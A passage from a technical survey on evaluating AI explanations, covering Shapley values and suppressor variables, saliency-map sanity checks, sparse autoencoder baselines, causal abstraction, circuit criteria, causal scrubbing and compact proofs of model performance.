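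Haufe and colleagues consider this a failure of the method. They hold that an attribution can serve its usual purposes only if it has the *statistical association property*, meaning that it marks a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all lack this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a doctor who sees a high score for a feature known to be irrelevant may wrongly distrust a good model. A high score for gender in a hiring model could mean either that the model exploits gender or that it removes the influence of gender from another feature. Tests that delete features don't expose the problem, because deleting *B* makes the predictions worse and so appears to confirm its score.

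The opposing view is that the scores are true to the model, because its formula contains *B* and changing the number in the *B* field changes the output. Three of the axioms together require these scores, so a method that gave *B* zero would break at least one of them. The model is the sum of a part that uses only *A* and a part that uses only *B*. Within each part the other feature is a dummy, so completeness gives *A* all of the first part's change and *B* all of the second's.

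The two sides are considering different changes. If the noise changes in the world, *A* and *B* move together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the *B* field, the output moves. An attribution of −6 is therefore accurate as a claim that the output depends on what is in the *B* field, but misleading if it is taken to mean that *B* by itself tells us something about the target, which it does not.

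The disagreement remains even when the method stays close to the data. If the signal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, observational Shapley values give *A* 2.25 and *B* −1.25. *B* gets a nonzero value because it becomes informative once we know *A*. For example, if *A* is 7, learning that *B* is 6 tells us that most of *A* is noise. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces this to collider bias, an association that appears between independent causes when we account for their common effect.

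A method called Pattern does give *B* zero. It relates the model's output to each feature separately, and the output *A − B* contains no noise, so it doesn't correlate with *B*. But looking at features one at a time can miss information that they carry only together, as *cc-Shapley* notes. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone is associated with the target, so neither could be called important under the statistical association property, even though the two together determine the target completely.

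It is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, though according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the frequency probably varies widely between fields. Using a transparent model does not prevent the distortion, because readers can see the formula *A − B* but cannot tell why *B* is in it without also knowing how the data were generated.

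### Proving that features guarantee an output

Readers have to work out for themselves what follows from an attribution score. João Marques-Silva and other researchers in automated reasoning have developed logic-based explanations, which have a definite logical meaning. Each explanation is a set of features that, at their actual values, guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would break the guarantee. The guarantee covers every possible input, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues' version of sufficiency measures how often a rationale holds in a population.

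A program can find such a set as follows:

1. Fix all the features at their actual values.
2. Release one feature and have a solver, a program that reasons about logical and numerical constraints, search for values of the released features that would change the output.
3. If the solver proves that there are none, leave the feature released. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat this for each of the other features.

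The order in which features are released can affect which explanation results. If a classifier can recognise a bird from its beak or its wings alone, either is a correct explanation, and releasing one first leaves the other.

Marques-Silva and his colleague Xuanxiang Huang have used small models to argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. For example, a model with two on/off features might output 1 whenever the first is on. When the first is off, it outputs 0 if the second is on and 4 if the second is off. When both are on, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 1.5, and the Shapley values for the input with both features on are 0 for the first and −0.5 for the second. These values correctly add up to the difference between the output and the average, but a reader who took zero to mean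 "irrelevant" would dismiss the only feature that guarantees the output.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation the proofs require. Fixing ten of 30 on/off features leaves about a million combinations of the other 20 to rule out. Solvers rarely need to check them one by one, but for neural networks the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proofs are quick for single decision trees and linear classifiers, and often practical for collections of trees and small networks. For image classifiers, researchers may accept a guarantee that covers only small changes to the remaining pixels. The proofs are far from feasible for networks the size of large language models.

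The guarantee can also be stronger than necessary, because it covers impossible records unless constraints exclude them. An explanation may therefore have to include features that make no difference for any real applicant.

### Why accept the axioms?

Haufe and colleagues regard axioms such as dummy as useful sanity checks, but not as a definition of a correct explanation. Additivity is even harder to defend on its own. The argument for the Shapley value depends on it, but an applicant whom a bank has refused has no obvious reason to care how the attribution scores would combine if the bank added two models together.

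Some desirable properties of attribution methods are incompatible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can match each model, stay stable across equally good models and order every pair of features. Two equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated pair. A ranking that matches each model must then change between them, while a stable ranking must be wrong about one model or leave the pair unranked.

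The best reply is to derive the axioms from the explanation's purpose. Freiesleben and König argue that a purpose can restore some notion of a right answer, because we can ask how well an explanation serves that purpose. Markus and colleagues similarly hold that the reason for wanting an explanation determines which of its properties matter most.

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to the dummy axiom. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Changing a field the model never uses can't do that, so the field should get a score of zero, as the axiom requires. To test this, they trained a linear model on loan records and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values than by observational ones. This was largely to be expected,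 because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change produced by resetting it. The example still shows how the purpose of an explanation can lead directly to a choice of method.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug uses the model only to learn about the disease. When several genes are correlated, the model may rely on one of them more or less arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes in real leukaemia data. Observational values, which break the dummy axiom, identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did.

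The purpose of an explanation can also settle the dispute about suppressors. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that the model uses *B*. A doctor who wants to know which measurements are signs of the disease needs an explanation that leaves *B* out, or at least describes its role.

The purpose of an explanation may still not settle the choice, as Shanklin and colleagues found for joint effects in credit notices. Haufe and colleagues add that nobody can formally prove that a mathematical definition captures what people wanted. They recommend finding out what the users of an explanation need to know before designing a method, and having specialists from several fields agree on the definition.

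## Testing an explanation by altering the model

Experiments on inputs alone can't distinguish the program that looks up sums from the one that carries digits. To test whether an explanation is true of a particular model, a researcher who has the weights can alter the network itself by scrambling what it has learned, overwriting a value in the middle of a calculation, or switching off some of its parts.

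### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea for saliency maps, which are heat maps for image classifiers.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in two ways. First, they randomised the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they compared the new map of an image with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a model's maps of CT scans stay the same when it is trained on randomly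 assigned diagnoses, the maps can't be showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the network was random. It also computes gradients, but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps look sharp and convincing, but they also look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in a picture without using any model.

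Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its change from the baseline, so the picture stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

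### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of its attribution scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which the method passes when the signs are included. How the weights are randomised also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

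The choice of task can also decide the outcome. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image shows a digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The evidence is mainly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to show that the method's maps sometimes depend on the weights.

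Binder and colleagues also point out that the usual measure of similarity between maps gives its best possible result, almost no similarity, when the maps are unrelated noise. A random number generator would therefore pass the test, although it ignores the model. Running the generator twice on the same unaltered network would reveal the problem, but the same check would not catch gradients, which are reproducible and still resemble noise.

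The other problem is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and an accurate map will leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information around the scrambled part. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the outputs before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated, so an accurate explanation should have stayed partly the same.

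These problems help explain why Binder and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation, which had done worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients in the randomisation test, did substantially better than both. The randomisation test can still detect a method that ignores the model, provided the scrambling changes what the network responds to. It is a poor way to rank methods, because a noisier map can score better than a more accurate one.

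### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each set of a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. They hope each direction stands for a feature, meaning a concept the model uses, such as legal terminology. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder indirectly, by how closely the sum reproduces the activations and whether a language model can describe when each feature is active.

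Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether words marked in other passages activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the gap was larger for small models. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

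A high score for a random network can be correct, because the network still passes on some of the structure of its input. For example, an explanation that says a feature is active whenever a particular word appears may be accurate. But the score can't show that the feature came from training. Heap and colleagues found that the spread of a feature's activity over different words did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in the randomised models they stayed tied to one or a few.

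In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were active much more often than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

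One experiment compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. The first version had a dictionary of random directions that training could not change. In the second, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature were random and fixed. The third, called soft-frozen, let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

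The soft-frozen version scored close to the ordinary one on most measures, including 0.88 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity. It also did about as well on an editing test, where a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people in Paris speak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

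The conclusion is sound, but the soft-frozen version is less random than the name "random baseline" suggests, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space are almost perpendicular, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any target. The versions with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on some measures. For one design, they reproduced 58 and 60 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder and 79 per cent for the soft-frozen one. On the editing test, the fixed random dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

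The fixed dictionary matched full training in one respect. Researchers often look for a single feature that predicts a concept such as sentiment, and the best feature was right 70 per cent of the time with either dictionary. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

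### Consistency within and between methods

When researchers can't check an explanation directly, they can at least check whether repeated explanations are consistent. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria. *Explanation method robustness* requires a single method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. *Explanatory robustness* requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same case but not about different cases.

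For two methods *A* and *B* and a case *z*, the requirement of agreement is

*d( A(z), φ(B(z)) ) < ε*

Here *d* measures the distance between explanations, *φ* converts *B*'s output into the same form as *A*'s (for example, a list of Shapley values into a heat map), and *ε* is the largest difference people will tolerate. Schuster and Boge let *ε* depend on the context.

Explanations should differ when the cases do. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would fail this requirement, but it would be perfectly stable, and two such methods would always agree. Schuster and Boge count two examples as failures: the saliency maps that changed little when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the model, and Rudin's nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They require explanations to differ only with some probability, because different cases sometimes deserve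 the same explanation.

Schuster and Boge borrow their reasoning from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If methods with unrelated weaknesses give the same answer, it is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. The argument fails if the methods share a weakness. For example, two methods might test the classifier that can recognise a bird from its beak or its wings alone by removing one part at a time, one by blurring it and the other by painting it grey. Both will wrongly indicate that neither part matters, because the classifier can still use the other part. A third method of the same kind would add nothing. Schuster and Boge accept that methods can agree and all be wrong, so they want each method to pass its own test first, but both methods in this example could pass that test.

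Schuster and Boge also treat the criteria as necessary for trust, which is too strict a test of whether an explanation is true. An accurate explanation doesn't become false when a worse method disagrees with it. Two methods may also disagree because they answer different questions, as the gradient and the Shapley value do. The two loan applicants with incomes just below and just above 20,000 need different explanations, however similar they are. The paper is purely conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to test how well consistency predicts correctness where the right explanation is known.

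### Swapping a value inside the network

A mechanistic explanation makes claims about steps, and researchers can test those by intervening between them. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and someone claims that it first computes *S = a + b* in a certain group of units and then adds *c*. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of those units. According to the explanation, it represents *S* = 9.
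2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the units with the recorded activity.
3. Work out what the explanation predicts. *S* is now 9 and *c* is still 3, so the output should be 12.
4. Compare the prediction with the network's output.

Without the swap, the output would be 6. If the output is still 6 after the swap, the rest of the network doesn't use those units, even if their activity correlates perfectly with *a + b*. If the units hold only *a*, and the network combines *b* and *c* elsewhere, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the recorded run had used (4, 2, 6), both accounts would have predicted 9, and the test couldn't have distinguished them.

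This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on one has the same effects as the matching intervention on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, and warns against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. Researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

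A network rarely keeps a variable such as *S* in a few units of its own, and may spread it over many units that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search therefore learns new coordinates for the activations, usually by rotating them, so that some coordinates carry only *S*. It fits this part of the explanation to the test by adjusting the rotation until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output, then measures accuracy on new examples.

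### Criteria for circuits

The simplest check on a proposed circuit is to switch off the rest of the network, often by fixing it at its average activity, and see whether the behaviour survives. Kevin Wang and colleagues added two stricter criteria in 2022, when they described a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the score on the task with only the named parts working. The three requirements are:

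*output fidelity: | F(M) − F(C) | is small*

*completeness: | F(M without K) − F(C without K) | is small for every group K of parts in C*

*minimality: for every part v in C, there is a group K of other parts in C for which | F(C without K) − F(C without K and v) | is large*

A bird classifier might have a wing detector and a beak detector, either of which is enough for a correct answer. A circuit containing only the wing detector answers correctly, like the whole model, so its output fidelity is perfect. But if we switch off the wing detector in both, the model still answers correctly and the circuit does not. The circuit is incomplete because it omits the beak detector, the model's backup.

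A circuit with both detectors is complete. It is also minimal, although removing either detector alone changes nothing, because minimality only requires each part to matter for some choice of *K*. The beak detector matters once the wing detector is off. If we added a third part that did nothing, removing it would have no effect for any *K*, so the circuit would not be minimal.

These criteria require testing the removal of every group of parts in a circuit, and a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million groups. Researchers therefore test only a selection, so an incomplete circuit can pass if they never try the group whose removal would show that something is missing. The scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts, much as attributions depend on a baseline.

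### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a whole explanation at once. A researcher using this method makes every replacement that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is correct, rather than predicting how the output will change.

In the addition example, suppose the input is (1, 2, 3). The explanation implies that the units for *S* depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*, so the researcher can replace their activity with that from any input where the sum is also 3, such as (3, 0, 7). The researcher can likewise replace the activity of the units for *c* with that from any input where *c* = 3, such as (8, 5, 3). For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the researcher uses activity from a random input. If the explanation is right, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6. But if the supposed *S*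 units actually hold *a*, and the supposed *c* units hold *b + c*, the output is 3 + 8 = 11.

The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures how much of its performance the network keeps. Because the replacements are random, the result is an average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Replacing unexplained parts with the worst possible values would give a stricter test. Vague explanations also pass more easily because they allow fewer replacements. For example, if someone claims only that the *S* units depend in some way on *a* and *b*, the new input must have the same *a* and *b*, so the claim passes even if the units hold only *a*. A causal scrubbing score therefore needs to be interpreted alongside how specific the explanation is.

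### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked the usual assumption that a network works in one particular way and that a good enough test will identify it. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

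They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then read the activity of each unit as the output of a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the readings that were consistent from layer to layer. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swaps gave exactly the results the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them.

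The same unit can be read in more than one way. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count everything above 0.2 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.6. When later layers are consistent with both readings, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

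The argument assumes that the rival explanations have the same purpose and level of detail, since a summary and a detailed account of one mechanism would not conflict. It also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The circuits only had to reproduce the output, so some of the 85 may differ just in parts that do nothing, and a completeness test could exclude others. That would not help with the 159 placements, which had already passed the swap test. Tiny networks that compute logic gates may also be unusually easy to reinterpret. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these networks and large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

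One reply they discuss is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for someone who only wants an edit that works. It is weaker for someone who needs to know what the network will do in untested conditions, where two mechanisms that have behaved the same so far may behave differently. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They find it more promising to combine several kinds of test and to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those in parts it would otherwise leave out. The evidence may also never settle the matter, as with rival formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions.

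### A flexible enough mapping fits almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection. Causal abstraction needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and the definition doesn't require that mapping to be a rotation or anything else simple. They prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

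- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some pattern of activity.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why. If the activations identify the input as (1, 2, 3), a complicated mapping can calculate 1 + 2 from them and label the result *S*, even if the network never adds *a* and *b* separately. When the researcher changes *S* to 9, the mapping has to turn the altered variables back into activations. By the third assumption, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network output 12, so the mapping can supply that pattern and the swap succeeds, even though the mapping calculated *S* and the network may not have.

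Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third may fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Proving that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so they also ran experiments. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the supposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. Using a flexible mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A misleading result evidently doesn't require the fifth assumption.

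One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear mapping came close to a perfect fit only after full training, while the most flexible mapping fitted at every stage. The restriction therefore helped the test distinguish a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Without it, researchers may find a mechanism that isn't there. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so a test limited to linear mappings may miss a real mechanism.

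Sutter and colleagues point out that the mapping in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting, and that it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs partly guards against this, though the mappings for random Pythia models did well on examples held back from training. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read a concept off a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn the concept by itself. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

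### Which tests can refute an explanation, and which can support one

| Test | What a failure counts against | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights or labels | The claim that the explanation reflects what the model learned | Very little, since noise can pass |
| Consistency within a method | The method's reliability, if the model's reasoning really stayed the same or really changed | Stability, which a wrong method can also have |
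| Agreement between methods | At least one method, if they answer the same question | The result is not a quirk of one method, if their errors are independent |
| Swapped internal values | The claim that certain units carry a certain variable | The proposed mechanism, against rivals that predict other outputs |
| Completeness and minimality | The claim that a circuit contains everything that matters, or nothing else | The choice of parts, but not an account of what they do |
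| Causal scrubbing | The claim that certain differences don't matter | The explanation as a whole, in proportion to how specific it is |

Refutation is more straightforward, but a failed test can have more than one cause. When Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies its first input before comparing it with the others, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with flexible mappings. Further experiments suggested that the network held the information and that the mapping was too weak to extract it. A failed swap refutes an explanation only if the explanation specifies exactly which units carry the variable and how. If a program has to search for them, the swap may have failed because the program didn't find them.

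Passing a test supports an explanation to the extent that a false explanation would probably have failed. Researchers can estimate this by running the test on something that should fail, such as a random network, a random dictionary or a deliberately wrong algorithm. They can also use a model in which someone has planted a known reason for its behavior. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a perfect score from the most flexible mapping is not evidence for the explanation, because the same mapping also fits the model before training. The near-perfect score from a linear mapping is evidence, because the untrained model does not get one, but other algorithms might fit just as well.

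## Proofs, simplicity and other theoretical grounds for preferring an explanation

Two rival explanations may both pass every test that researchers have tried. Philosophers of science call deciding between them the problem of theory choice. The problem arose in interpretability when two groups studied small networks trained on the same task and described different mechanisms.

The task comes from group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how operations combine. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these rearrangements and has to pick which of the 120 has the same effect as doing one after the other.

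Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the networks' units respond to yes/no properties instead. For example, a unit might be inactive whenever the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to place 5, and otherwise raise the score of every answer that doesn't move it there. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two mechanisms inconsistent with each other and point out that researchers without agreed criteria can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

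### What the two accounts left out

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the Chughtai and Stander groups had both described real patterns in single units, and that every network they examined had both patterns. Neither group had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box. Stander and colleagues' account left so much freedom in the weights that a network could fit it and still perform badly.

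The new explanation is geometric. If we label the corners of a triangle 1, 2 and 3, every rearrangement of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle. Five objects need five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, each unit handles one ordered pair of these points, so a complete set has 25 units. When we undo the two input rearrangements in a possible answer, every point returns to its place if the answer is right. If it is wrong, some points end up in other points' positions, and the units together lower that answer's score.

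This explanation also solved a puzzle from the 2023 paper. Networks learn one of the two ways to represent the rearrangements as 4×4 matrices much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common one needs at least five points and 25 units, and the rare one at least ten points and 100 units.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A more detailed account isn't necessarily a truer one, so Wu and colleagues tested theirs with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works as follows:

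1. Study the network and propose an explanation of how it performs its task.
2. Use the explanation to write a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a number.
3. Prove that this number can never be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
4. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, have the program assume that this part does as much harm as it possibly could.
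5. Run the program. Its output is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, and the record of the calculation completes the proof.

The third step ensures that a wrong explanation can't make the program return a bound that is too high, though the program may return a useless one, such as 0 per cent.

Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by the tightness of the bound (how close it is to the true accuracy) and by the length of the proof, which they estimate from the number of arithmetic operations. Neither measure means much alone, because running the network on every possible input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network, and a one-line proof can show that accuracy is at least 0 per cent. A good explanation should allow a tighter bound for the same length of proof, or a shorter proof of the same bound.

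Proof length can distinguish programs that give the same outputs. If a program adds two-digit numbers by carrying, a proof that it is correct needs to check only 100 pairs of units digits and 200 combinations of tens digits and carry. If a program looks up the sums in a table, the proof has to check all 10,000 entries, because any of them could be wrong. Falsely claiming that the second program carries digits would not shorten the proof, which would still have to compare every entry with the result of carrying.

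### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers trained from different random starting points. Each had one layer and about 8,000 weights, and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

Their explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct connection that bypasses the attention step.

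They wrote 102 proof strategies. One checks all 16.8 million possible inputs. Another, the cubic proof, takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. To show that the transformer handles (17, 5, 40, 23), for instance, the proof checks sequences such as (17, 17, 40, 23) and (5, 5, 40, 23), which contain at most three different numbers. The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic and save more computation by using the rest of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers together.

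| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter again, but its bound drops another 25 points because the explanation is only approximately true. Part of the explanation is that attention depends only on the size of each number, and the real networks depart slightly from this. For proofs that used this simplification, Gross and colleagues found that the bound tended to be tighter for networks with smaller departures. That supports their claim that tightness reflects fidelity, although the relationship was loose and accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation even in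 the group of proofs with the clearest trend.

The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When a certain number is even, the first part is 10 and the second is 0, and when it is odd they are the other way round, so the sum is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues used a trick that moves the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum, which in this case gives 10. Without the trick, the bound in the last row of the table falls from 0.702 to 0.349, although the explanation of the network is the same and the proof is about as long. In another sub-cubic proof, a cruder way of estimating errors reduced the bound from 0.633 to about 0.000003, again with no change to the explanation.

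### What the proofs showed about the group networks

Wu and colleagues' program uses their explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads in the copy and how much the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the right answer leads by 6 points and the difference can't exceed 4, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be as large as 8, the program counts the network's answer as wrong. The explanation's symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so the program has to run the copy only once.

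They trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and it took about a third as long as checking every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Stander and colleagues' account, known as the coset explanation, gave a lower bound of 0 per cent for every network.

In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found that the weights departed from their explanation. Some networks, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. The researchers had not noticed these gaps in their understanding until the proofs failed. The guarantee averaged 91.7 per cent on the 55 networks with neither of the two departures they had identified.

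Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of zero is still only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account contains true observations, and Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a program. A tight bound from a short proof is much stronger evidence in favour of an explanation. They consider interventions on the network weaker support than such a proof, because when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset mechanism, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

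Wu and colleagues kept the observations of both groups in the dispute rather than choosing the simpler account. They rejected the claim that either set of observations was a full mechanism, and added enough detail to predict performance from the weights. These predictions cover about half of the networks, so what the others do is still partly unknown.

### Why the proofs don't scale yet

Small unexplained errors are the main mathematical obstacle. Suppose an approximation introduces an error of 0.01, and each of ten later layers could at most double it but in practice leaves it about the same size. The final error is about 0.01, but a proof that uses only the doubling limit has to allow for 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or about 10, which may be more than the right answer's lead over the other answers.

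Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single layer, where part of the attention calculation multiplies four matrices together. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. Multiplying the matrices in full avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up.

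Writing the proofs is also slow. Researchers have had to write each one by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as the key bottleneck for larger models. The examples it lists are all toy tasks: finding a maximum, adding numbers on a clock face, and combining elements of a group. It suggests getting the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so that training would replace some of the handwork. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard extending compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. Nobody has yet used one to settle a dispute about the mechanism of a large language model.

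### Surprise accounting

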